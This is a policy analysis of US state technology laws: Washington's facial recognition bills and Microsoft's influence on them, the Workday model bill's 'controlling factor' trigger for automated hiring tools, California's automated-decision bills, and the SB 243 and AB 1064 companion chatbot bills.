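The first condition might have made the pause permanent. One poor product among the five would have blocked the other four. Also, smaller differences become statistically significant as a test includes more photos, so a very large test could fail a system over a gap too small to matter in practice.

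According to Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019), the House technology committee replaced the moratorium in February 2019 with a duty to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data. The Appropriations Committee then cut the bill to a single rule that police could not rely on a match alone to establish probable cause. Ryu, who sat on that committee, declined to recommend this version of her bill. It died in the House Rules Committee, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654*.

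Microsoft's lawyer told legislators that HB 1654 would block beneficial government uses. The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs and a bankers' group also opposed the bill. The Department of Licensing, which uses facial recognition to catch people applying for licenses under several names, said the bill would prevent it from issuing enhanced driver's licenses unless it received an exemption.

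HB 1654 limited only what government agencies could buy and use themselves. Senator Reuven Carlyle, whose privacy bill contained the lighter rules that Microsoft supported, described it poorly when he told reporters he did not believe in government deciding whether people could use "a commercial application."

Representative Debra Entenman's HB 2856, introduced in January 2020, avoided some of these problems. It had a fixed end date of July 1, 2023, and exempted the Department of Licensing. But it also covered stores, hotels and other businesses open to the public. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) records that all nine members of the technology committee, including the Republicans, supported it. The opponents who testified were the sheriffs' association, the Association of Washington Business, Motorola Solutions and Axon, which makes police body cameras. LegiScan's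 *Bill Texts* shows that the bill went to the Rules Committee two days after the committee vote and died there. Neither moratorium bill reached a floor vote.

Representative Zack Hudgins, who chaired the technology committee, proposed something in between. His HB 2761 would have let police use facial recognition only with explicit permission from their city council, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *House and Senate consider differing facial recognition bills* (2020).

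### Nguyen's bill and his employer

The sponsor of SB 6280, Senator Joe Nguyen, was a program manager at Microsoft. At the bill's first hearing, in January 2020, he sat among the legislators while Microsoft's Ryan Harkins praised the sponsors' work. MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a copy of a WIRED article from that month, describes the hearing and notes that the facial recognition rules in Nguyen's and Carlyle's bills mostly matched suggestions Microsoft had published in 2018.

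A Microsoft lobbyist was giving Hawaii legislators a draft of the Washington bill in late 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. The company had the text before Washington legislators held a hearing on it and already saw it as a model for other states, though this doesn't prove that Microsoft wrote the bill.

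Nguyen told WIRED that he would rather not have to work at Microsoft, but that being a legislator was a part-time job and he had "three kids and a mortgage." He said he was worried about misuse of the technology, such as tracking protesters, and was "putting more regulation and oversight over the tech industry." He also pointed out that the bill would need many votes besides his own. When the bill became law, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked Nguyen in a blog post and mentioned that Nguyen worked for the company.

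In Bloomberg Law's 2024 profile *AI State-Law Champ's Influence Grows With Political Adaptation*, Nguyen denied that Microsoft had undue influence over him and said he had never spoken to his employers about legislative business. Yet in 2020 he had said he met with representatives of several large technology companies, including Microsoft. Both statements can be true if he meant that he never discussed legislation with his managers. He left Microsoft in 2022 and still owned up to $29,999 of its stock at the time of the profile.

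His job at Microsoft does not alone explain why he changed course, because he already worked there when he co-sponsored Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019), the Senate's version of the moratorium, a year earlier. He may have decided that a moratorium could not pass. He reasoned that way about the privacy bill, telling Bloomberg Law that he had nothing against letting residents sue but saw no point in supporting it when technology companies were opposed. Companies can influence a legislator who reasons this way without persuading him that a measure is bad, as long as he knows they will oppose it.

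At the January hearing, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU told Nguyen that his bill ignored marginalized communities. Nguyen said he had met plenty of their representatives. Lee answered that respecting those communities would mean pausing until the public could say whether it wanted facial recognition. Nguyen's bill addressed only how agencies should use it.

Police and their suppliers disliked the bill for the opposite reason. The sheriffs' association said nobody expects privacy in a public place, so police should not need a warrant to scan faces there. Motorola also found the warrant requirement too onerous, and Axon worried that outside testing could expose trade secrets. Although Microsoft preferred SB 6280, much of the industry would have been happier with no law.

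### The stronger House version

The Senate passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18 on February 19, 2020. In a statement from Washington Senate Democrats, Nguyen said that companies making the technology "don't care about the moral implications involved." The House rewrote the bill and passed its version 63 to 33 on March 6.

According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the House version adopted something like Hudgins's approach. An agency could not use the technology until its city council or other governing body had approved the agency's plan at the start and then adopted its final report. Residents could ask a court to stop violations. The House also added rules for businesses, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation.

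In its notice *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020), the Association of Washington Cities urged its members to contact legislators immediately and ask them to remove the right to sue. Cities had their own reason to object, since they would be the defendants in suits over government use and would have to pay the legal fees of residents who won. The clause's removal therefore can't be attributed to Microsoft alone.

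The Senate refused the House changes and then rejected a first compromise. On the last day of the session, both chambers accepted a second, by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

| | HB 1654 as introduced | HB 2856 as it left committee | SB 6280, House version | SB 6280 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
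| Government use | Illegal until three conditions hold | Illegal until July 2023 | Legal once a governing body approves | Legal after notice and a public report |
| Agencies already using it | Must stop | Must stop | Must suspend use until they comply | Must report when their contract expires |
| Warrant | For monitoring public spaces | Not applicable during the ban | For any surveillance, with exceptions | For live identification and tracking, with exceptions |
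| Businesses | Not covered | Ban in places open to the public | Notice, consent and testing rules | Not covered |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, including damages | Yes, including damages | Court orders against agencies, damages from businesses | None |

Entenman called the result "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Hudgins conceded that it wasn't perfect and said he looked forward to working with the bill's task force on improvements. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 31 but vetoed the task force because the budget had no money for it. The ACLU had opposed the bill even with a task force. ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* objected that the veto had also taken away community members' chance to participate.

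If SB 6280 displaced anything, it was more likely the House version than either moratorium bill, because the House had passed its version. But the Senate had rejected that version, and without a compromise the most likely outcome was no law, as happened with the privacy act.

### What the law requires

The law took effect on July 1, 2021, and covers state and local agencies. It exempts the Department of Licensing's matching system, systems that federal rules require, and identity checks that agencies conduct with federal officials at airports and seaports. Unlocking a device with one's face doesn't count as facial recognition under the law.

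Suppose a city's police department wants to buy a system. According to training slides from the state's privacy office, Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), the department must:

1. File a notice with the city council stating what it wants the system for.
2. Draft an accountability report covering the vendor, the data involved, the rate of false matches, the effects on civil rights and minority groups, and who may use the system and when.
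3. Take public comments and hold at least three community meetings.
4. Publish the final report at least 90 days before using the system, and update it every two years.

The council receives the report but does not have to approve it. The department must consider the public's objections, but it can go ahead even if everyone at the three meetings opposes the purchase. Agencies that already had a system need to prepare a report only when their contract expires, according to MRSC's guidance for local governments.

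Agencies must train operators in the system's capabilities and limits and in how to interpret its output. If a match contributes to a decision about someone's housing, job, loan, health care or access to food, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. The ACLU of Washington objected that reviewers often defer to a computer's answer, and that the law in effect lets agencies use face matching to deny people basic necessities. In *All Bark, No Bite*, a law journal blog post, Coplan (2021) added that the reviewers can be the agency's own employees.

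Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance, for identifying people in real time or close to it, and for persistent tracking. They don't need one in an emergency, or if they have a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one. House Democrats summarized this as a warrant requirement for law enforcement "use, except in emergency situations," but the requirement is much narrower. As Coplan pointed out, police can take a face from recorded footage and run it through a database without a warrant. This gap is large because leads often come from recordings, and the sheriffs' association told legislators that police treat a match as a lead, much like an anonymous tip.

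The ACLU overstated the gap in the other direction when it said agencies could scan whole crowds at stadiums "without any restrictions." The warrant rule seems to cover identifying people in a live crowd. Agencies also may not use facial recognition on people because of their race, religion or political views, or to record how they exercise their right to free speech. Police can't rely on a match alone for probable cause, which was the only rule left in HB 1654 when it died. They also can't search for a match to a sketch, and they must tell defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them.

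The law has no private right of action. Bloomberg Law reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, but the Legislature's final summary lists no enforcement provision. If an agency ignored the procedure, Coplan asked, "who will stop them?" Criminal defendants provide a partial check because they will learn about a match and can challenge it in court, but someone whom police wrongly investigate and never charge may not find out about the match.

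### Whether rules legitimize the technology

The ACLU's main objection was that regulation would "legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of face surveillance. A moratorium requires supporters of the technology to persuade the legislature before agencies can use it, while SB 6280 leaves opponents to persuade the legislature to stop agencies that have already bought systems, trained staff and published their reports. These agencies can also say they are following the law. A witness at the House hearing said the industry wanted "a façade of responsibility" to avoid the debate over whether to allow the technology at all.

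Washington had no pause for the law to end, which weakens this argument. In 2019 a witness for HB 1654 cited ACLU records requests showing that dozens of agencies in the state had acquired facial recognition systems or were considering them. Almost none had public approval or substantive written rules. If SB 6280 had failed, those agencies could have carried on as before. The law was a step backward only if it took the place of a moratorium that could have passed soon.

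There is little evidence that a moratorium could have passed. The unanimous committee vote for HB 2856 is the best sign of support, but a committee vote commits members to less than a floor vote does. House leaders may have left the bill in the Rules Committee because they expected a compromise on SB 6280, which would be displacement in the strict sense, or because they found too few votes to pass it. The bill's public history is consistent with both explanations.

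The new law did not prevent local bans. Kent Reporter's *King County Council approves facial recognition technology ban* reports that the council voted 9 to 0 on June 1, 2021, a month before the law took effect, to ban facial recognition in county government, including the sheriff's office. The only exception was for complying with a federal law on missing children. Li's *King County, Wash., Bans Government Facial Recognition* notes that departments also may not use information that comes from the technology, so they can't get around the ban by having someone else run the search. Bellingham has a ban too.

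The unanimous vote against facial recognition in Washington's largest county is only limited evidence that state rules failed to make the technology respectable, because the ban covers only the county's own departments. Seattle, the county's largest city, runs its own police force, so the ACLU had to ask the mayor for a separate ban. At the state level, the privacy office was still training agencies on the 2020 rules in late 2023. The ACLU predicted this, but one would also expect it if a moratorium never had the votes to pass.

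Results in other states were also mixed. Early in 2020, legislators in California, Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho introduced bills with text that mirrored Washington's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2261* (2020) describes a California proposal from that February that was stricter in some ways. It covered businesses as well as agencies and required people's consent before anyone added their face to a database, unless there was probable cause to believe they had committed a serious crime. Legislators in Hawaii, who had received Microsoft's draft directly, turned to a moratorium instead, but the pandemic shut down their session before they finished.

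### Whether testing reduces bias

Microsoft told its critics that the law would make facial recognition fairer. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, Smith argued that no customer wants a flawed system, but customers can't tell which systems are flawed unless outsiders can test them. The law therefore requires vendors that sell to Washington agencies to provide an application programming interface (API) through which testers can submit images and see the results. If a test finds "material unfair performance differences" between groups, the vendor has 90 days to put in place a plan to reduce them. Nguyen thought fixes made for Washington would benefit people everywhere, because vendors sell the same software in other states.

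That argument is plausible, and it is the best one for the law over a single-state moratorium. But the law only requires vendors to permit tests, and neither the Legislature's summary nor Smith's post mentions anyone who must run them. Opponents at the House hearing asked who would approve a vendor's plan and what would happen if the plan didn't work. They also objected that agencies could use a system on the public while testing continued.

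A year earlier, in 2019, Microsoft had turned against the House version of the privacy bill after legislators added a stricter requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft had grounds to object, since perhaps no system could meet that standard. Still, the testing it supported required only that companies with bad results make a plan to address them, while the testing it opposed would have kept their products off the market.

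The API requirement also suited Microsoft better than some of its competitors because Microsoft already offered facial recognition through its cloud service. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill at the House hearing. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary of the testimony, one objection was that the requirement was unfair to small developers, whose software is mostly built for government and not publicly available. Those developers wanted the option of taking part in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's research had already found higher error rates for some demographic groups, as Smith mentioned, so buyers had somewhat more information than his argument implied.

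Nobody seems to have shown that the law made any system less biased. That would be difficult to show, because vendors had other reasons to improve their products and one state's agencies are a small part of the market. Better accuracy would also address only part of the ACLU's objection. The group wanted a pause partly because the software misidentified women and people of color, but also because a system that never made mistakes would be a more powerful tool for watching people.

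### The record since 2021

There appears to be no published study of how well agencies have complied with the law. Even counting the reports would be hard, because local agencies file them with their own councils or commissions. State agencies file with the Technology Services Board, which must post the reports it receives, according to *Facial Recognition* from WaTech, the state's technology agency.

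WaTech itself issued one notice in August 2023, when its director announced that a new login system for state services might let residents choose to verify their identity by voice or face. *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (Kehoe, 2023) states that the agency had already consulted the state's Office of Equity and its Department of Services for the Blind, and would follow the law's reporting rules if it chose facial recognition. This is how the law is supposed to work, with the public hearing about a plan before the agency has picked a product. But WaTech also posts the notices and trains other agencies in the rules, so its compliance is weak evidence that a small police department would comply.

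If few agencies have filed, that could mean that few use facial recognition or that many don't report it. A Seattle case from before the law took effect makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Police detectives there had been using Clearview AI, which searches three billion images copied from the internet, since at least September 2019, in apparent violation of a city surveillance ordinance. A member of the public discovered this through a public records request, according to the ACLU of Washington (2020).

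SB 6280 relies on agencies to report themselves, so it could easily miss use like this. Detectives could also have ignored the moratorium in HB 1654, but that bill would have let anyone who discovered the searches sue and barred prosecutors from using the results in court.

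## Wording that narrows a law: the Workday model for automated hiring

Workday, which sells human resources software, including tools that sort job applicants, promoted a model bill to state legislators in 2023 and 2024. The bill relied on self-reporting even more heavily than Washington's facial recognition law, because a company could in practice decide for itself that the law did not apply. The bill dealt with automated decisions in general, and much of the argument over it was about the phrase "controlling factor" in a definition.

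### How the text reached six states

Reporters obtained a draft of the model and described it in March 2024 in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The draft was marked confidential, but some legislators and their aides apparently had copies. Early that year, bills that closely resembled central parts of the draft were introduced in six states: New York and Washington (January 8), Connecticut and Rhode Island (February 7), Illinois (February 8) and California (February 15). Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Rhode Island or Illinois. That is plausible, since Virginia's privacy template also reached legislators who had never consulted the industry.

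Workday had a lot at stake. More than half of Fortune 500 companies used its software, and its platform processed nearly one in four U.S. job applications, according to Laufer's *Workday’s Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (2024), a company presentation for state legislators. Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Another executive presented the company's ideas to a multistate group of legislators that Senator James Maroney of Connecticut had convened.

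Some sponsors were open about Workday's help. Maroney said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Key language in his bill matched the model nearly word for word. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. He had also talked to a California legislator with a similar bill, because he wanted to spare companies "opposing or discrete legal regimes." Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California announced her bill in a press release that quoted Morse as saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development."

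This is the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff described. Jarrell Cook, a Workday lobbyist, made much the same point when he told Washington legislators that few of them had run for office "thinking about AI as often as we do."

### The trigger, tried on one hiring tool

The model applied only to tools that a developer had "specifically developed and marketed," or "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision." A consequential decision is one with a large effect on a person's life, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. The Record found nearly identical language in bills from at least six states.

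Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. A tool scores all of them, and a recruiter sees only the 100 with the highest scores and chooses the ten people to hire. Does the law apply to the tool?

Under the "controlling factor" wording, the employer would argue that a person chose everyone it hired. A rejected applicant would answer that nobody looked at the other 900 applications, so the score alone decided those. The applicant seems to have the better argument, even on Workday's own account of the phrase. The company said it wanted to separate decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop" and accountable for the result, and a recruiter who never sees an application is not informed about that applicant.

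But the applicant would also have to show that the developer built and marketed the tool for this purpose. If the developer sold it to help recruiters organize their reading, the law might not cover it, even though the employer used it to reject 900 people. California's version, AB 2930, had nearly the same definition. The analysis *AB 2930* (2024), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, lists eight terms that the bill defined, and "controlling factor" is not among them.

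Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, set a lower threshold, covering AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that "assists in making a consequential decision" and "is capable of altering the outcome." The definition expressly included "any content, decision, prediction, or recommendation" about a person that a company used as a basis for its decision. The score in the example meets this test for all 1,000 applicants, regardless of the recruiter's final choice or the developer's marketing.

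In May 2026, Colorado replaced that law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision. It must also affect the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

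A score that removes 900 people from the recruiter's list clearly fits this definition. The 90 people whom the recruiter saw and turned down are a harder case, because the law gives people an explanation and a chance at human review only if the tool materially influenced the decision against them. If the recruiter never saw the scores, the employer could say that the tool had helped these 90 people and a person had rejected them. Under the 2024 test, it was enough that the output could have altered the outcome, so this problem did not arise. Colorado's attorney general may define "materially influence" further by rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

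Small changes to the example show further differences between the three triggers. The recruiter might be able to open all 1,000 applications, sorted by score, but stop reading after about the first hundred. Or the tool might only summarize each résumé without scoring it.

| What the recruiter works from | "Controlling factor" (Workday model) | "Substantial factor" (Colorado, 2024) | "Materially influence" (Colorado, 2026) |
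|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 highest scorers | Arguable, and depends on the tool's marketing | Covered | Covered |
| All 1,000, sorted by score | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Summaries without scores | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

A summary that leaves out an applicant's best job can hurt her as much as a low score, which is a reason to prefer the 2024 wording. But that wording could also apply to a manager who asks a chatbot to condense a stack of cover letters. The 2026 law excludes tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. For applicants screened out by a score, however, the 2026 law is much closer to the 2024 law than to the Workday model.

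Workday had a legitimate reason to want a threshold, since a law without one would cover nearly every office computer. But companies would be the first to judge whether software was a "controlling factor" in their own hiring. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the term "a loophole that swallows the entire law," because no company would admit that software controlled its hiring, and the bills required no independent audit that could prove otherwise.

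### Assessments instead of audits

The model called for impact assessments instead of audits. An impact assessment is a written review of a tool's risks that the developer or deployer can do itself. AB 2930 would have required one every year, covering the tool's purpose and outputs, the data it used, its possible effects by sex, race, age and other characteristics, the safeguards against discrimination, and how people would use or monitor the tool.

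A Workday spokesperson called such assessments a "tried and tested tool." Scherer objected that a company reviewing its own product has a conflict of interest, while an auditor is at least "theoretically impartial."

In the hiring example, the finding can depend on who reviews the process, even when all the numbers are accurate. Suppose 600 of the applicants are men and 400 are women, and the top 100 includes 75 men and 25 women. The tool has passed 12.5 percent of the men and 6.25 percent of the women. If the recruiter then hires six men and four women, the overall hiring rate is 1 percent for both. A company that assessed its whole hiring process could truthfully report no disparity, while an auditor who examined only the tool would find that men were twice as likely to pass it.

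An audit is no guarantee either, particularly if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors would also need cooperation from both the developer and its customer because, as Laufer pointed out, developers cannot see their customers' data or how customers have configured the software. AB 2930 tried to make self-assessments more credible by letting the state's Civil Rights Department demand copies and seek penalties of up to $10,000 from companies that did not provide them. An official could then ask why an assessment left out the tool's own pass rates, but a company that considered its tool outside the law would have no assessment to send.

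### Notices and lawsuits

The same problem affected the right to notice. AB 2930 would have given deployers new duties to notify people who were subject to an automated decision and, if technically feasible, to accommodate anyone who asked not to be subject to one. But Hayley Tsukayama of EFF pointed out that under the model's wording, an employer that said its tool was not a controlling factor would not have to tell workers about it. An applicant among the 900 might never learn that software had screened her out, so she would have no reason to complain. Scherer called the gaps in notice "the overarching No. 1 problem with all of these bills."

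The model also gave workers no way to sue over breaches of its new duties, such as a missing notice or a careless assessment. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said most people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. They often can under older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was already suing Workday in federal court, claiming that its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday said the suit had no merit.

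AB 2930 would have let the attorney general, district attorneys, and county and city lawyers sue to enforce those duties, with penalties of $25,000 per violation in discrimination cases. A company would first have had 45 days to fix the problem. Virginia's privacy law is narrower, since only the attorney general can enforce it. Critics still doubted that public offices could police every workplace.

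For a later California bill, AB 1018, the state's Department of Justice expected to need three more deputy attorneys general and the Civil Rights Department eight more staff, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). That would be enough to investigate some large employers and software companies, but not to check whether ordinary employers had classified their tools correctly.

### Counting the copies

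In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), the ACLU and Brown University tried to measure how far the Workday model had spread. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, dating from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, with three model bills: Workday's, one that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released in December 2023, and one that ALEC completed in August 2024.

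Their program split each text into sentences, ignored those with fewer than ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as a match if at least ten sentences in the model bill were at least 80 percent similar to text in it.

| Model bill | Matches in 2023 | Matches in 2024 | Matches in 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
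| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All nine Workday matches were state bills. Three came from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Washington, Rhode Island and Oklahoma. The results largely confirmed The Record's reporting and added Oklahoma's HB 3835, but Connecticut's SB 2 did not qualify as a match.

That omission points to limits in the method, because Maroney had told a reporter that Workday sent him its text. The program checked only the latest version of each bill, so it would miss language that legislators had removed. For bills of more than 5,000 words, it checked only the passages around AI terms. Either limit could explain the result. Legislators can also copy one decisive definition and write the rest of a bill themselves, in which case the bill will never reach ten matching sentences.

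The program could also make the opposite error. If a legislator copied the model's definition but changed "controlling" to "substantial," the two sentences would still be more than 90 percent similar. The program would treat the bill as a copy on that point, even though the change would make the law cover many more hiring tools.

Matching also cannot show who copied whom. Pham and colleagues said they could not explain the three Workday matches from 2023 because they did not know when the company had shared its draft. Legislators may already have had it, or Workday may have drawn on their bills. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, traces AB 2930, Colorado's 2024 law and the Connecticut bill to AB 331, an earlier California bill. In Maryland, Morse urged legislators to follow Bauer-Kahan's lead. The "Workday model" may therefore draw heavily on a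 legislator's work. The direction of copying is also unclear for the Lawyers' Committee model, which has four matches from a year that was almost over when the group released it.

A looser definition of copying gives a higher count. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America union, warns members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states. The number comes from a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Colorado is one of the 11, yet the guide also lists Colorado's 2024 law among its examples of pro-worker legislation. Bills from a common source can evidently differ enough for a union to support one and oppose another.

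The decline to a single match in 2025 may reflect the bad publicity, as Pham and colleagues suggested. It may also reflect Colorado's law, which by then gave legislators an enacted text to copy. The numbers are too small to choose between these explanations. The ACLU is also a party to the dispute, since it opposes the Workday model, which Venzke criticized in The Record, and endorsed a bill in Congress that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee text. However, the study applied the same threshold to all three models and noted that the term "model bill" does not imply that a bill is good or bad.

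### California's AB 2930: Workday against the Chamber of Commerce

Businesses were divided over the model. Microsoft and Workday supported AB 2930, but the California Chamber of Commerce and various trade associations opposed it. A coalition that included the state's branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the advocacy group TechEquity said it would support the bill if Bauer-Kahan strengthened it.

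The split among businesses makes sense given who would do the work. Laufer stressed in the presentation that developers "don't make consequential decisions" and that deployers deal directly with the people affected. Under AB 2930, a software company would have had to assess its products and document them for customers. Employers would have had to assess their own use of each tool, notify applicants and arrange alternatives for people who opted out. Employers with fewer than 25 employees would not have had to write assessments unless a tool affected more than 999 people, so in the example above, even a tiny firm would have lost the exemption. A large developer can also spread the cost of compliance over thousands of customers, and may find it easier to sell hiring software if it can show that the software meets a legal standard.

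Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that in 2024 Workday moved from endorsing the bill to supporting it only if amended. Morse called this "disappointing" and blamed changes that legislators had already made. The text on file with the California Legislature shows that by July 3, 2024, the bill used "substantial factor" in place of "controlling factor." That change may well be a reason for Workday's shift, but the bill had changed in other ways too.

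In mid-August, Bauer-Kahan's bill was narrowed to cover only employment. It had previously also covered housing, education, health care, finance, criminal justice and voting, among other things. Senator Thomas Umberg still asked to move it to the inactive file on August 31, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930*. This happened about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

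### AB 1018 and the limits of concession

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018. Its official sponsors were SEIU California and TechEquity Action, which had wanted a stronger bill before. The version they backed covered any system used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. It required impact assessments, independent audits, and a chance for people to correct their data and appeal. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16 in June, and two Senate committees approved it. Opponents included the Consumer Technology Association and the American Staffing Association.

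This history suggests that a light first draft does not always end the discussion. Workday's language gave the unions and advocates something to amend, and a year later they had a considerably stronger bill that one chamber was willing to pass.

The broad trigger had drawbacks, however, and some of the strongest evidence of them came from public agencies. The State Water Board told the Senate that the bill's definition was vague enough to cover Excel workbooks. The University of California's health system expected the bill to cost it $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterward. The courts feared losing the tools they use to assess defendants before trial, because the nonprofits and universities that make them might not bother to comply. These agencies had reason to estimate high, since they would have had to obey the law, but their objections are still harder to dismiss than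 a software company's.

On September 12, 2025, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that she would use the time to talk with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) described the pause as a commitment to "getting this critical legislation right." Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns helped stop the bill.

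The bill returned in August 2026 with much weaker requirements. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC), which opposed the bill, listed the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The new version dropped impact assessments and third-party audits, applied several duties only when a decision went against someone, and extended the deadline for certain notices from five days to 30. It required less of developers than Workday had once proposed, since impact assessments were the main accountability tool in the company's own model.

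Some of the new language came from Colorado's 2026 replacement law or a shared source. The August 28 text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, defines "adverse outcome" almost word for word as Colorado does. Employers would have had to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days, as in Colorado.

The bill kept its broad trigger, so it would have covered the tool that scored 1,000 applicants, but a one-line exemption would have removed much of the protection this gave them. Employers would not have had to send the notice after "sorting by a covered ADS of resumes based on bona fide occupational qualifications" (an ADS is an automated decision system). An employer would surely have argued that its scores measured such qualifications. The 900 applicants whom the recruiter never saw could still have appealed if the employer had more than 25 employees,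 but the employer could have skipped the notice that explained how to appeal.

OCBC called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill. It objected to any new set of state rules and to the risk of civil liability, which no change in wording could have resolved. On August 30, a day before the session ended, the bill was still waiting for a vote in the full Senate. It missed the deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

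Neither California bill passed, so neither displaced a stronger law. Bauer-Kahan gave up most of AB 2930's scope and then AB 1018's assessments and audits, but still got no law in either session, so the bills are not evidence that concessions win over opponents. The 2025 version might have passed the Senate if she had forced a vote, but Newsom might have vetoed it.

In 2026, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, as Alajaji (2026) noted for EFF in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it prohibits employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, a ban no other state has. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the worker must receive a notice afterward. Those two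 adverbs will probably cause the same arguments as "controlling factor," since an employer can again point to a manager who signed off. The ban and the corroboration rule apply to discipline and dismissal, so they would not help any of the 1,000 applicants for the ten jobs.

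## Competing bills in the same session: chatbots and children

In September 2025, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan postponed her bill on automated decisions. That same month, California's legislature passed another of her bills and a less restrictive rival bill, both on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that talk like a friend or romantic partner and can maintain a relationship over many conversations. Parents had sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character.AI, a companion service, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their teenagers' suicides.

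Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 required companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots met a strict safety test. The legislature passed both bills, including the stronger AB 1064, and sent them to Governor Gavin Newsom.

### What the two bills required

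The table compares the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025).

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | All users, with extra rules for minors | Children under 18 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters |
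| Main duty | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if users could think otherwise; maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Keep the chatbot from children unless it is "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful conduct |
| When a user counts as a minor | The company knows it | Until 2027, the company knows it; from 2027, unless the company has reasonably determined otherwise |
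| Public enforcement | None specified | Attorney general, $25,000 per violation |
| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A harmed child or a parent can recover actual and punitive damages |

For known minors, SB 243 also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. AB 1064 listed a much wider range of conduct, including encouraging violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

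AB 1064 was the stricter bill, but its definition of a companion chatbot was narrower in one respect. A chatbot had to do all three things in the table, so a homework tutor that never asked students how they felt would have been exempt. Bauer-Kahan took the definition from a New York law to keep state rules uniform, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that also reproduces Newsom's veto message. AB 1064 was stricter because it would have required companies to achieve a result, whereas SB 243 requires them to take certain steps.

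CCIA, the technology trade group, led the coalition against AB 1064 and argued that no general-purpose chatbot could guarantee that result. It said a chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child without knowing that she had an eating disorder, and the company would be liable. CCIA also asked how a chatbot that had to put accuracy ahead of a child's beliefs should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus. It predicted that companies would shut minors out, including from tutoring and translation tools.

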